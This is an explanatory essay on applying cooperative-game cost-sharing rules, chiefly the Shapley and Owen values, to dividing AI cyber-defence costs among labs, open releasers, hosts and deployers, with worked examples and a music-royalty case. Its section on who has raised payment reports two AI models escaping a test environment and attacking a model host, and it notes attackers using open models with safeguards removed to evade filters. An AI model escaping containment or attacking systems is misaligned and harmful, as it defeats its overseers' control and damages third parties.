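# Shapley values and other cost-sharing rules for dividing AI defence costs among many contributors

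## The problem of dividing a shared defence bill

A cost-sharing rule is a procedure for dividing a shared cost among several parties. Such a rule can divide the cost of a runway among airlines, a water system among towns, or an injury among the firms a court holds liable. Several of these rules come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what parties can achieve through binding agreements. The best known, the Shapley value, charges each party the amount it adds to the cost when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could have joined. The airport rule splits the cost of each level of a facility equally among the parties that need at least that level. The nucleolus is the division that makes the strongest objection by any group as weak as possible.

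AI has created a new shared cost. Hospitals, ministries and website owners spend money to protect against harm from people using AI or from AI systems acting on their own, and many companies helped make that spending necessary. The defence bill is the part of this spending, over a stated period, that somebody wants to divide.

Patching software is the clearest item on the bill. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind 70% of websites. The US National Security Agency told businesses to fix the flaws immediately or take their sites offline, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two law students. Governments also do some of this work themselves. Two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, as ITPro's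 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. Another item is incident response, which means containing an attack and getting systems running again. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, which relays a Reuters report, describes cybersecurity firms with more requests for help than they could handle. A third item is screening, such as a synthetic DNA maker checking its orders for dangerous sequences. Companies did all of these things before AI, so how much of the spending belongs in the bill is a separate question.

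Four kinds of organisation contribute to the need for defence. A frontier lab develops the most capable models and usually sells access without publishing the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. An open releaser publishes the weights for others to run and modify. A host stores models or runs them for others. A deployer builds a model into a product or service. One company can play several roles (Google trains frontier models and runs a cloud business), and one attack can involve all four. For example, a lab's model might find a flaw, and attackers might exploit it with an open model because, according to the same Mint piece, downloadable models with their safeguards removed let them avoid the labs' filters. A host would supply the download or the computing power, and a deployer's coding tool could let someone with little skill carry out the attack.

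### Why tracing each party's effect does not divide the bill

The natural first step is to establish what each party did, but this is hard. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but may not know how the models fail. They add that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the case of one company that supplies training data, a second that trains the base model, a third that fine-tunes it and a fourth that deploys it. If a user then causes harm, it is difficult to prove what proportion each company contributed.

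Even if investigators could work out exactly what the bill would have been without any given party, they could not divide it on that basis. A party's but-for share is the amount by which the whole bill would fall if that party alone had been absent. Suppose a lab and a host must split a defence bill of 100. The lab's model can do damage only if someone runs it, and the host has nothing dangerous to run without the lab. The bill would have been zero if either had been absent, so each but-for share is 100, and the two sum to 200, which is more than the actual bill.

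Either party alone might instead have caused the whole cost. For example, the lab might also run its model on its own machines, and the host might also offer an equally capable model from someone else. The bill would then stay at 100 if either party were removed, so both but-for shares would be zero and neither party would owe anything for a cost that the two of them plainly produced.

The parties are the organisations among whom the bill is to be divided. N is the set of all parties, and i is any one of them. A group S is any subset of N. (Game theorists call this a "coalition", though its members need not have agreed on anything.) The cost function c assigns a cost c(S) to every group. For a defence bill, c(S) is what the bill would have been if only the members of S had acted, so c(N) is the actual bill and c(∅), the cost for the empty group, is zero. Setting c(∅) to zero assumes that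 the bill already excludes whatever defenders would have spent anyway. With four parties there are 15 non-empty groups, and for 14 of them c(S) describes a situation that never occurred.

The added cost of party i, when it joins a group S to which it does not yet belong, is

c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S).

A division is a list of payments, x_i for each party i, that sum to c(N). A division need not be fair. Charging the lab 100 and the host nothing is a division, and so is charging them 50 each.

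| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| c(lab) | 0 | 100 |
| c(host) | 0 | 100 |
| c(lab and host) | 100 | 100 |
| But-for share of each | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of but-for shares | 200 | 0 |

In these terms, a party's but-for share is the cost it adds when it joins last, c(N) − c(N without i). The table shows that the added cost depends on the order of joining. Where both parties are needed, the host adds nothing if it joins first and 100 if it joins second. Where either is enough, the host adds 100 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second.

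For two parties the size of the error has a simple formula. The but-for shares of the lab and the host sum to 2c(lab and host) − c(lab) − c(host), which differs from the bill by

c(lab and host) − c(lab) − c(host).

This quantity is the joint part of the cost, which appears only when both the lab and the host are present. It is +100 in the first case and −100 in the second, where the two separate costs overlap. But-for shares add up to the bill only when the joint part is zero. In that case the lab and the host have run up two separate costs, so dividing the bill is hardly a problem.

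One could scale the but-for shares so that they add up to the bill. Where both parties are needed, this gives 50 each, which looks reasonable. Where either is enough, both shares are zero, so there is nothing to scale. With more parties, scaling can fail badly even when the sum of the shares is positive. Suppose an attack needs the lab and at least one of two hosts. The lab's but-for share is 100, and each host's is zero because the attack could have used the other. Scaling then charges the lab the entire bill, although there would have been no cost without a host.

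### Sharing a facility and sharing a harm

Much of the theory of cost sharing grew up around facilities. Suppose three hosts each need an incident-response team. A team costs 60 for one host, 80 for two and 90 for all three. Separately they would pay 180, so by joining together they save half. The general condition is that for any two groups S and T with no member in common,

c(S ∪ T) ≤ c(S) + c(T),

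which mathematicians call subadditivity. *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025) builds the saving into its definition of a cost game, as a model in which players can reduce their cost by forming coalitions. Subadditivity gives the parties a reason to join, but a bad division can take the reason away again. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), a paper on allocating financial risk, spells out the limit: if the members of a group together pay more than the group's own cost, they will leave and look for a better arrangement. Two of the three hosts would walk out if their shares came to 85, since they could hire a team for 80.

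When the parties have caused a harm, c(S) is the bill if only S had acted, and combining parties may not produce a saving. The indispensable lab and host would cost nothing separately and 100 together, so the inequality is reversed. The inequality can still hold in other cases, for example when two open releasers publish models with the same abilities and one round of patching deals with both.

The bigger difference is that no party can leave the arrangement. A host that dislikes its share of a common response team can hire its own people, but a lab that dislikes its share of a defence bill cannot go back and act alone, so c(lab) only describes what would have happened if it had. The usual argument for a facility-sharing rule, that everyone joins willingly because nobody pays more than they would alone, therefore does not apply. No division could meet that standard in the lab-and-host case,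 because both have a stand-alone cost of zero and there is 100 to pay. The formulas work equally well on either kind of cost function, so it is easy to miss that their justification has changed. Shares in a harm have to be based on a statute, a court decision or a prior contract.

The same spending can pose either problem. When hospitals pool their money for a response team, they are sharing the cost of a facility they need for protection. The other problem is working out what the labs, open releasers, hosts and deployers that made the team necessary owe towards it.

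### Who has raised the question of payment

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Later that month Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, complained that the basic question of who should pay when models go wrong had gone unanswered. He proposed strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, and suggested that a model's hosting provider and user might be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then recover the whole loss from either one, but the two defendants would still have to divide the cost between them.

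The question reached a wider public with OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter of 27 August 2026. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Citigroup, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). TechInformed later put the number above 150. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. They asked every organisation to raise its security standards, security companies to test defences against frontier models, and governments to fund cyber defence, beginning with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. The signatories proposed no amounts, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), and no way of splitting the cost.

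Critics replied that the labs were passing on costs they had created. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer which ships ever more capable models while warning of disaster is "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." *Big AI broke the internet* (2026), published by the partisan outlet Blaze Media, accused the companies of shifting responsibility onto everyone else. It quoted the software entrepreneur Jon Stokes, who wanted labs to supply their best models at cost, or preferably with a subsidy, for hardening infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, granted that many lab leaders act in good faith, but objected to companies that advance quickly, then pause to write letters asking others to deal with the consequences.

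The complaint about the letter is only partly fair, because the signatories also asked frontier AI companies for "significant funding", and some companies have committed money, before or after the letter. Mint's *Futile to resist?* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash from Anthropic, and a $1 billion pledge from OpenAI towards defensive tools, training and other help. But Anthropic's usage credits are a discount on its own product, and nobody can judge whether OpenAI's $1 billion is generous without knowing the total cost of defence and having a rule for OpenAI's share.

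Martin also doubted that there was much of a bill yet. In September he called the evidence that malicious hackers had used AI to damaging effect "incredibly thin". By early December, however, AI-assisted hacking had compromised more than 100 companies' websites within weeks, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), a Reuters report from a conference in New York. The executives there did not agree on who should pay. Steve Cahillane of Kraft Heinz wanted model makers to take more responsibility but was unsure who should bear the cost of attacks. Carol Tome of UPS said any resolution had to be "situation-specific", and Amin Vahdat of Google compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable for what people do with their machines.

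According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers bear only some of the potential cost of AI risks, investment in resilience is small relative to those risks, and how much governments should pay remains open. The law does not close this gap. The EU's AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures at each layer of an AI system. This matters because whoever bears the loss has the incentive to invest in preventing it. Liability also mostly concerns damage, so a hospital that patches in time has a defence cost but no damage to sue over.

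A tax is the main alternative to a sharing rule. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys taxes on profits, AI services and specific AI activities, partly as a way to fund regulatory capacity. A tax needs a base and a rate, but not an estimate of the defence costs each group of companies would have created on its own.

### Whether anyone has proposed a cooperative-game rule

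No scheme or proposal appears to divide AI defence costs by the Shapley value, the nucleolus or any related rule. Three searches of research preprints posted since mid-2024 found none, but they would have missed one that exists only in a policy paper or on a company's website.

Some papers come close to addressing this problem. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses a cooperative-game rule to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. To avoid systematically underpaying any subset of creators, it uses a version of the core rather than the Shapley value. The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could get by itself. The scheme divides a gain among people it is meant to keep involved, so it is much closer to the shared facility than to the shared harm.

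*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mentions that the Shapley value can apportion blame, and reports the objection that those who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame. The objection has force if c(S) measures work done, but if it measures defence costs, a lab's useful work increases its share of the bill only to the extent that the work raised those costs.

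*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) comes closest to this problem in its choice of parties, since it splits responsibility for a harm among the companies in a deployment chain. It scores each component's contribution to the harm, maps the components to the companies behind them, and weights several dimensions of responsibility by their importance. The method starts from an observed harm, but much of a defence bill covers protection against attacks that never happen.

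## Deciding which costs and which parties to count

Before anyone can apply a sharing rule, someone has to decide which costs to include in the total and which parties to count. Companies have as much reason to fight over these decisions as over the rule.

### How much of the spending is due to AI

In April 2026 the UK government announced a further £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including that of small and medium-sized businesses. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, was mostly about AI. It said that nationally significant cyber incidents had more than doubled in 2025 and that hostile states and criminals were increasingly using automated AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses. But the money will go through existing schemes, and the Cabinet Office did not say how much of it is a response to AI.

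One can defend counting almost any amount from nothing to £90 million as an AI defence cost. Perhaps all of it counts, because it is new money announced alongside a warning about AI. If spending should instead follow the number of incidents, and AI explains the whole increase, then AI accounts for a little over half of current incidents and so for a little over £45 million. Or perhaps none of it counts, because the voluntary pledge that the government promoted at the same time asks firms to make security a board responsibility, join a free warning service and require a basic security certificate from suppliers, all of which were sensible before AI.

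The labs' own funding, such as Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's $1 billion pledge, is also hard to classify. AI companies are paying, but defenders who use this help to search their software will mostly find flaws that people wrote into it years ago. Some of those flaws needed a patch anyway, and AI only made the patch urgent. If a repair costing 10 would have happened in 2030 and happens in 2026 instead, AI caused only the added cost of doing it early and in a hurry, which might be 3 or 4.

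The baseline is what defenders would have spent if none of the parties had acted. Write C(S) for total defence spending when only the members of S act. The baseline is then C(∅), and the cost function is

c(S) = C(S) − C(∅).

The Shapley value divides an error in the baseline equally among all parties, however much each contributed to the costs. Suppose total spending is 240 and the true baseline is 140, so four parties should split a bill of 100. If an investigator puts the baseline at 100, the bill becomes 140. The cost of every non-empty group rises by 40, and in any order of joining, the first party to join bears the extra 40. Each party comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each pays 10 more. A small deployer whose product raised nobody's costs would owe 10, and the frontier lab's share would rise by the same amount.

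The amount charged also depends on whether the baseline is a world without AI or a world without these particular parties. For example, a foreign lab outside the scheme might sell a model that could have supported the same attacks. If the baseline leaves out all AI, the parties inside the scheme pay for the foreign lab's model as well as their own. If the baseline includes the foreign model, they can say that the attacks would have happened without them, and their bill shrinks towards zero. A better approach is to use the no-AI baseline, list the foreign lab as a party, calculate its share and let the taxpayer cover it.

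A no-AI baseline removes AI's benefits to defenders as well as the costs it adds. If AI adds 100 to the cost of defence and saves 30 through better tools, the net cost is 70. Labs would favour the net figure, but they have usually sold those tools at a profit, so crediting them with the full saving would reward them twice.

### Traceable costs and the period

A cost belongs to one party alone if it arises whenever that party acts, whoever else acts, and never otherwise. On the face of it, the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was OpenAI's alone. It would be joint if the attack had also required a weakness in Hugging Face's own security. A large but-for share doesn't show that a cost belongs to one party, because when a lab and a host are both necessary for a cost, each has a large but-for share even though neither could have caused the cost alone.

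Charging traceable costs first, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did with dams that served several purposes, does not change a party's total under the Shapley value. A cost that only one party causes is part of that party's added cost in every order of joining, so the average already includes it. Charging these costs first does leave investigators with fewer hypothetical situations to estimate. Under a cruder rule, such as dividing all costs in proportion to revenue, it would also change how much each party pays.

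What a party has already contributed to defence should count towards its share, valued at what it cost the party. Suppose Anthropic could supply $100 million of usage credits for $30 million in computing costs. If the credits counted at list price, Anthropic could settle $100 million of its share by spending $30 million.

The choice of period also favours some parties over others. A lab can withdraw a model it hosts, but a developer that releases weights openly cannot recall downloaded copies, so a model published in 2026 may still be adding to defence costs in 2029. A one-year bill would miss most of those later costs. A longer period would include them, but it would charge today's parties based on forecasts, and some of those parties may have left the business by the end. Annual bills that keep charging for older releases would avoid both problems, provided someone tracks which old models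 attackers still use.

### Firms, models or roles

If an attack costs 100 and needs one lab and one host, each pays 50 under the Shapley value. If there are nine hosts and any one of them would have been enough, the cost arises when the lab joins, unless the lab joins before all the hosts. That happens in one order out of ten, so the lab pays 90 and the nine hosts share the other 10. If the attack needs all nine hosts, each of the ten companies pays 10. The lab's share is therefore 10, 50 or 90, depending on how many hosts are counted and whether the attack needs all of them or just one.

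Counting models as parties makes this worse. If a lab has published ten similar models and the attack needed any one of them plus a host, the host pays about 91 and the lab pays 9 for all ten models. Publishing more models would cut the lab's bill, so the list should at least treat all of a company's models as belonging to one payer. Companies could also exploit this effect by splitting themselves up.

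Lichtman (2024), a law professor at UCLA, makes this sensitivity a main objection to the Shapley value in an essay for the Cato Institute. In the essay's example, a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker together create $120 of value by renovating a flat, and each receives $40. If an estate agent's help is also necessary, each of the four receives $30. If the work then requires three painters instead of one, all six people receive $20. If any one of the three painters could do all the painting, Lichtman gives each painter $10 and everyone else $30.

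Lichtman's figures of $10 and $30 come from dividing the money among the four trades first and then dividing the painters' $30 among the painters. The ordinary Shapley value gives each painter $2 and the other three workers $38 each. A painter adds value only when arriving after the decorator, the furniture maker and the agent but before the other two painters, which happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders. Lichtman's rule is less sensitive to the number of painters.

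### Whether to count vendors, users and attackers

Software vendors also make defence necessary, alongside labs, open releasers, hosts and deployers. The two PHP flaws that OpenAI's model found would have needed no patch if PHP's developers had not written them. Adding the vendor as a third necessary party cuts the lab's and the host's shares from 50 to 33 each. That may be fair when the vendor is a large company that ships careless code, but PHP is free software, and there may be nobody to bill.

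Users raise the same question, and Google's Amin Vahdat was making roughly this point when he compared AI developers with computer manufacturers. But nearly all users do no harm, and there are too many to list individually. A scheme that counted users would have to treat the harmful ones, who in most cases are the attackers, as a single party.

Leaving attackers off the list may look wrong, because they are a necessary cause of every deliberate attack. Suppose a lab's model causes costs of 40 by accident, and attackers who need both the lab and a host cause another 60. If the attackers are counted, the lab owes 60, the host 20 and the attackers 20. If they are not, the lab owes 70 and the host 30. The attackers will not pay, so someone else must cover their 20. If the lab and the host split it equally, they pay 70 and 30, the same as if the attackers had not been counted. If they split it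 in proportion to their own shares, the lab pays 75 and the host 25. If the public covers it, the lab pays 60 and the host 20, so each company pays only for its own part in the harm.

This last version is appealing because governments already pay for policing, and the calculation would show how much of the bill is due to crime. But it also gives every company a reason to lengthen the list of necessary parties, since each added party that cannot pay shifts part of the cost from the companies to the taxpayer.

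### Dividing first among roles, then within each role

The division by trades is called the Owen value. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed it in 1977 for cases where the parties fall into known groups. Like the Shapley value, it charges each party its average added cost, but it averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

Suppose an attack needs a lab and a host. The attack costs 100 if host A is involved (with or without host B) and 60 if only host B is. The calculation has two stages.

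1. Treat the two hosts as one party. The lab and the hosts are both necessary for the 100, so each role owes 50.
2. Work out what the hosts would have owed with only one of them present. With A alone the role would have owed half of 100, which is 50. With B alone it would have owed half of 60, which is 30. If A joins first, A pays 50 and B nothing. If B joins first, B pays 30 and A the remaining 20. On average A pays 35 and B pays 15.

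| | Lab | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Owen value | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The main argument for the Owen value is that the lab still pays 50 if a third host enters the market and the total cost stays the same. The number of hosts is largely an accident, and it seems a poor reason for a lab to pay 50 in one year and 75 in another.

The Owen value also needs far fewer estimates. With four roles of five firms each, there are 1,048,575 non-empty groups, and the ordinary Shapley value may depend on the cost of every one. The Owen value uses only the 975 groups that split at most one role, with every other role either wholly included or wholly left out. That is still far too many to investigate separately, but a model of how attacks work could plausibly supply the estimates.

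The case against the Owen value is that the number of interchangeable hosts should affect the shares. If any of nine hosts would have done, no single host could have prevented the attack by refusing, but the lab could have. On this view, the lab should owe its 90. The Owen value also shifts the argument from how to count firms to how to define roles. If four roles are all necessary, each owes 25, but if someone divides hosts into model libraries and cloud providers, and both are necessary, each of the five roles owes 20. A company such as Google would also have several roles.

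Groups are less contentious when their members have one owner. Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado (1997), in *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees*, studied such a case, in which an airline can own many of the aircraft that use a runway. A lab and its models fit that pattern, but rival hosts have different owners, so a scheme that groups them needs some other reason, such as a law that gives all hosts the same duties. The two-stage division still looks like the better starting point for a defence bill, provided somebody fixes the roles before anyone knows what they will cost.

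### How rival experts fought over the parties in a royalty case

A long dispute over music royalties shows what happens when nobody has settled which costs and parties to count. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three US judges, sets what streaming services must pay songwriters and music publishers for the use of songs, but not what they pay record companies for recordings. In the Phonorecords III proceeding, which covered 2018 to 2022, the judges relied mainly on Shapley calculations. These divided a gain rather than a cost, but the arithmetic is the same. Each expert had to decide who the parties were, and the Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2019) records the argument.

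Leslie Marx, Spotify's expert, built two models. Her baseline had one owner of all music rights, one streaming service representing the whole industry, and other distributors such as satellite radio. Her alternative separated the publishers from the record companies. This raised the total that rights holders received, because a service now needed two suppliers instead of one.

The copyright owners' experts, Joshua Gans and Richard Watt, objected to treating the streaming services as one. Real services compete and can replace each other, so merging them inflates their share, just as merging nine interchangeable hosts raises the hosts' share from 10 to 50. Marx agreed that she had merged them to offset the rights holders' market power. The judges accepted this as consistent with Shapley analysis and pointed out that Gans had done much the same in an Australian case, and Watt in a 2010 article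 on music radio.

Watt reworked Marx's model with three streaming services. Gans assumed that publishers and record companies should earn equal profits, as equally indispensable suppliers, rather than running a full Shapley calculation. Because record companies have higher costs, this gave them $2.50 in royalties for every $1 paid to publishers.

The judges redacted most of Marx's and Watt's results in the published determination, but some can be worked out from other figures. The judges derived their final rate, 15.1% of streaming revenue, by combining Marx's highest total for all royalties with Gans's ratio. That ratio gives publishers 1 part in 3.5, so Marx's total must have been about 53% of revenue. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), gives the judges' range of reasonable rates as 11.8% to 18.3%. The top of the range combines Gans's ratio with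 Watt's lowest total, so that total must have been about 64%. The bottom combines Marx's highest total with her own ratio, which must have been about 3.5 to 1.

| Expert | Parties in the model | All royalties, share of revenue | Record companies' royalties per $1 to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx (for Spotify) | Publishers and record companies, merged or separate; one streaming service; other distributors | About 53% at most | About $3.50 |
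| Watt (for copyright owners) | Publishers; record companies; three streaming services | About 64% at least | Redacted |
| Gans (for copyright owners) | Publishers and record companies, with equal profits assumed | Not calculated | $2.50 |

Each side's expert produced a total that favoured that side, and the list of parties was only one reason. Watt also argued that Marx's 2015 data understated the services' revenue and that Marx had counted costs that did not belong in the model, and the judges agreed that Marx's totals were too low. Dividing AI defence costs would provoke the same disputes over which period to use and which costs to count.

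The judges combined results from several models. They took Marx's highest total as a minimum and Watt's lowest as a maximum, reasoning that Marx had had no chance to answer Watt's rebuttal. They kept Gans's ratio but rejected the royalty rates he had calculated with it. They gave Watt's ratio no weight because he had started from Marx's data and reached a very different result, and nobody had adequately explained the difference. The decision raised the headline rate from 10.5% to 15.1%, phased in over five years. One of the three judges dissented.

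The streaming services appealed, arguing among other things that the judges could not borrow a ratio from a model they had rejected. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the judges had found fault with Gans's prices, not his ratio, and had discretion to weigh the evidence this way. The court still sent the case back because the judges had given too little notice of the new rate structure, had not properly explained why they set aside an earlier settlement as a benchmark, and had redefined a key term without identifying their authority to do so. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023) kept the 15.1% and otherwise returned to a structure based on the earlier settlement. It appeared in August 2023, more than seven years after the proceeding began and seven months after the period it covered had ended.

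So a Shapley-based figure can survive in court, but the ruling is weaker support for the method than it looks. Lichtman notes in the Cato Institute essay that nearly every side had hired an economist who praised or at least tolerated the Shapley value, so nobody seriously challenged its use. He also points out that the judges could set only the publishers' share. Record companies could still charge whatever the market would bear, so the other parties may not have received the shares calculated in the models. A regulator with power over domestic labs but not foreign ones, or over hosts but not software vendors, would face the same problem.

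## Charging each party its average added cost

The economists in the royalty case disagreed about the inputs to the Shapley value, but hardly anyone questioned the formula. A company asked to pay a share of defence costs would want a reason to accept that formula. Supporters argue that the calculation looks fair and that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. Both arguments are easier to follow for a water supply than for AI.

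Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, imagined three municipalities that can build waterworks separately or together. The costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

Building separately would cost 12.2, so the joint project saves 1.6. A and C save nothing by building together without B, because B lies between them.

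Suppose the municipalities join one at a time, and each pays the cost it adds when it joins. There are six possible orders.

| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| C, B, A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Average | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

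Each row adds up to the total cost of 10.6, because its payments are the successive increases in cost from zero to that total. The averages, which are the Shapley values, therefore also add up to 10.6, apart from rounding.

With n parties, the general formula for party i's share is

φ_i(c) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of parties in S, and n! (n factorial) is the number of orders in which n parties can join. In words: take each group that party i could join, work out how much i would add to its cost, multiply by the fraction of orders in which exactly that group is already there when i arrives, and add up the results.

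A can arrive to find nobody, B, C, or both. The fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so A pays

(1/3 × 6.5) + (1/6 × 6.1) + (1/6 × 6.5) + (1/3 × 5.3) = 6.03.

### Splitting each joint part equally

One can calculate the same shares without using joining orders. The joint part of a group is what remains of its cost after subtracting the joint parts of all the smaller groups inside it. For a single municipality, it is the cost of building alone. A and B together cost 10.3, which is 0.4 less than their separate costs, so their joint part is −0.4. The same subtraction gives zero for A and C, and −0.4 for B and C. All three together cost 10.6, while the joint parts of the single municipalities and the pairs add up to 11.4, so the joint part of all three is −0.8.

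Now divide each joint part equally among the municipalities that produce it.

| Joint part | Amount | A's part | B's part | C's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | | |
| B | 4.2 | | 4.2 | |
| C | 1.5 | | | 1.5 |
| A and B | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| B and C | −0.4 | | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| All three | −0.8 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Total | 10.6 | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

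The answers match because averaging over the orders of joining splits each joint part equally among the parties it needs. For example, A and B together save 0.4. In any order, this saving appears when the later of the two joins, and that municipality gets all of it. Each is the later one in half the orders, so on average they get 0.2 each. The saving of 0.8 goes to whichever municipality joins last of all, and each does so in a third of the orders. In general, a joint part that needs k parties falls on the one of them that joins last, and each is last equally often.

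The table also explains why B saves the most, 0.67 against 0.47 each for A and C. Every saving needs B.

The same split resolves the cases where but-for shares failed. A lab and a host with a defence bill of 100 owe 50 each, whether both were necessary or either would have been enough. If the attack needed the lab and either of two hosts, the lab owes about 67 and each host about 17.

### Four conditions that only one rule meets

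Many other rules also produce shares that add up. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the value in the early 1950s, defended his by listing conditions, or axioms, that a division ought to satisfy and proving that no other rule satisfies all of them. The modern list has four:

- **Full recovery:** the payments add up to the bill.
- **Equal treatment:** two parties pay the same if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
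- **Nothing for adding nothing:** a party that adds zero to every group pays zero.
- **Additivity:** if two bills are combined into one, each party pays the sum of what it would have paid on each.

(Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three, because Shapley's first axiom covered both full recovery and the party that adds nothing.)

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a cost of 100 arises only if a lab and a host both act, regardless of what a deployer does. The deployer adds nothing to the cost, so it pays nothing. The lab and the host are interchangeable, so they pay the same amount, and full recovery requires their payments to total 100, so each pays 50. The same reasoning determines the shares of any bill that consists of a single joint part. Every other bill is a sum of joint parts, so by additivity each party pays the sum of its shares of those parts.

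Anyone who accepts the four axioms therefore has to accept the Shapley value. But Shapley wrote them for games in general, and a rule for dividing AI defence costs may not have to satisfy all of them.

**Full recovery** matters more for gains than for costs. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a project worth 1 that fails if any member is missing. Each member's added contribution is 1, but there isn't enough money to pay everyone 1. A regulator dividing a cost can collect more than the total. If a lab and a host are both necessary for a cost of 100, the regulator can charge each of them 100 and collect 200. This might be good policy, since each company would have a reason to spend up to 100 on preventing the cost. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harmful activity from taxes that spread costs and gains more evenly or fund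 regulators, and double charging would be the first kind. A scheme needs full recovery if its purpose is to cover a bill, but not if its main purpose is to change behaviour.

**Equal treatment** is more contentious, because parties count as equal whenever they add the same costs, even if they differ in other ways. In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) found a case where this goes wrong. They wanted to divide credit for a model's performance between the training data and the developer of the learning algorithm, and they included an older algorithm for comparison. A developer could submit a copy of the older algorithm under a new name. The two would be interchangeable, so the developer would get as much credit as the original algorithm despite doing no work. Yona and colleagues solved this by treating the older algorithm as common knowledge and crediting the developer only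 with improvements on it.

That solution would work badly for costs. Suppose an open releaser publishes a model that adds 100 to the defence bill, and a second company publishes an identical copy. Under equal treatment, each owes 50. If the first model counts as background, the copier owes nothing. This would let any company avoid paying by coming second, and in a race between labs it is easy to claim that a rival was about to release the same thing anyway. The copier would call it fair to owe nothing, since the model was already available, but equal treatment looks like the better default here, as long as the two companies behaved equally well.

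The condition **nothing for adding nothing** seems indispensable, because the only ground for charging the parties to a harm is what they did. But it protects fewer companies than one might expect, because a party is exempt only if it would add no cost to any possible group, including groups that never existed. If a lab and a host could each have caused the whole bill alone, neither is exempt, even though removing either one would have left the bill unchanged.

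The same issue arises in a familiar philosophical example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits first. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of how computer scientists formalise causes and responsibility, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) report that one established measure gives Billy no responsibility. A measure based on the Shapley value gives each of them half. Baier and colleagues see reason to prefer the equal split, because Suzy and Billy did the same thing with the same information. By the same argument, if two labs sell models that can write the same exploit and attackers happen to pick one, both labs should pay.

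### Whether additivity is only a convenience

Additivity lets officials divide a patching bill and a DNA-screening bill separately and then add up the shares. The proof also uses it to extend the result from single joint parts to every possible bill, and critics suspect that this is why it is on the list. Fairness can depend on the total a party pays. Suppose a legislature decides that no small deployer should pay more than 10. A deployer that owes 8 for patching and 8 for screening pays 16 if the cap applies to each bill, and 10 if it applies to the sum. A cap on the sum violates additivity, but few people would call it unfair for that reason.

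One reply is that additivity prevents many quarrels between companies over which items belong on which bill. Young and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied 18 municipalities in southern Sweden. They wanted to leave out direct costs, which a municipality would bear however it got its water, but they could not always identify them. For example, the cost of pumping water up to a local reservoir could depend on the pressure at the end of the regional pipeline. They therefore preferred rules, such as the Shapley value, under which moving a direct cost into or out of the shared bill doesn't change what anyone pays in total.

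*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) gives a more technical reply. It proves that additivity need not hold across unrelated bills, only when one combines a single cost function with versions of itself in which only some of the parties count. So a supporter of the Shapley value need not claim that a patching bill has anything to do with a screening bill. The cap still fails this narrower condition, which also covers adding a bill to itself. If a deployer owes 8 on a bill, it would have to pay 16 when that bill is doubled.

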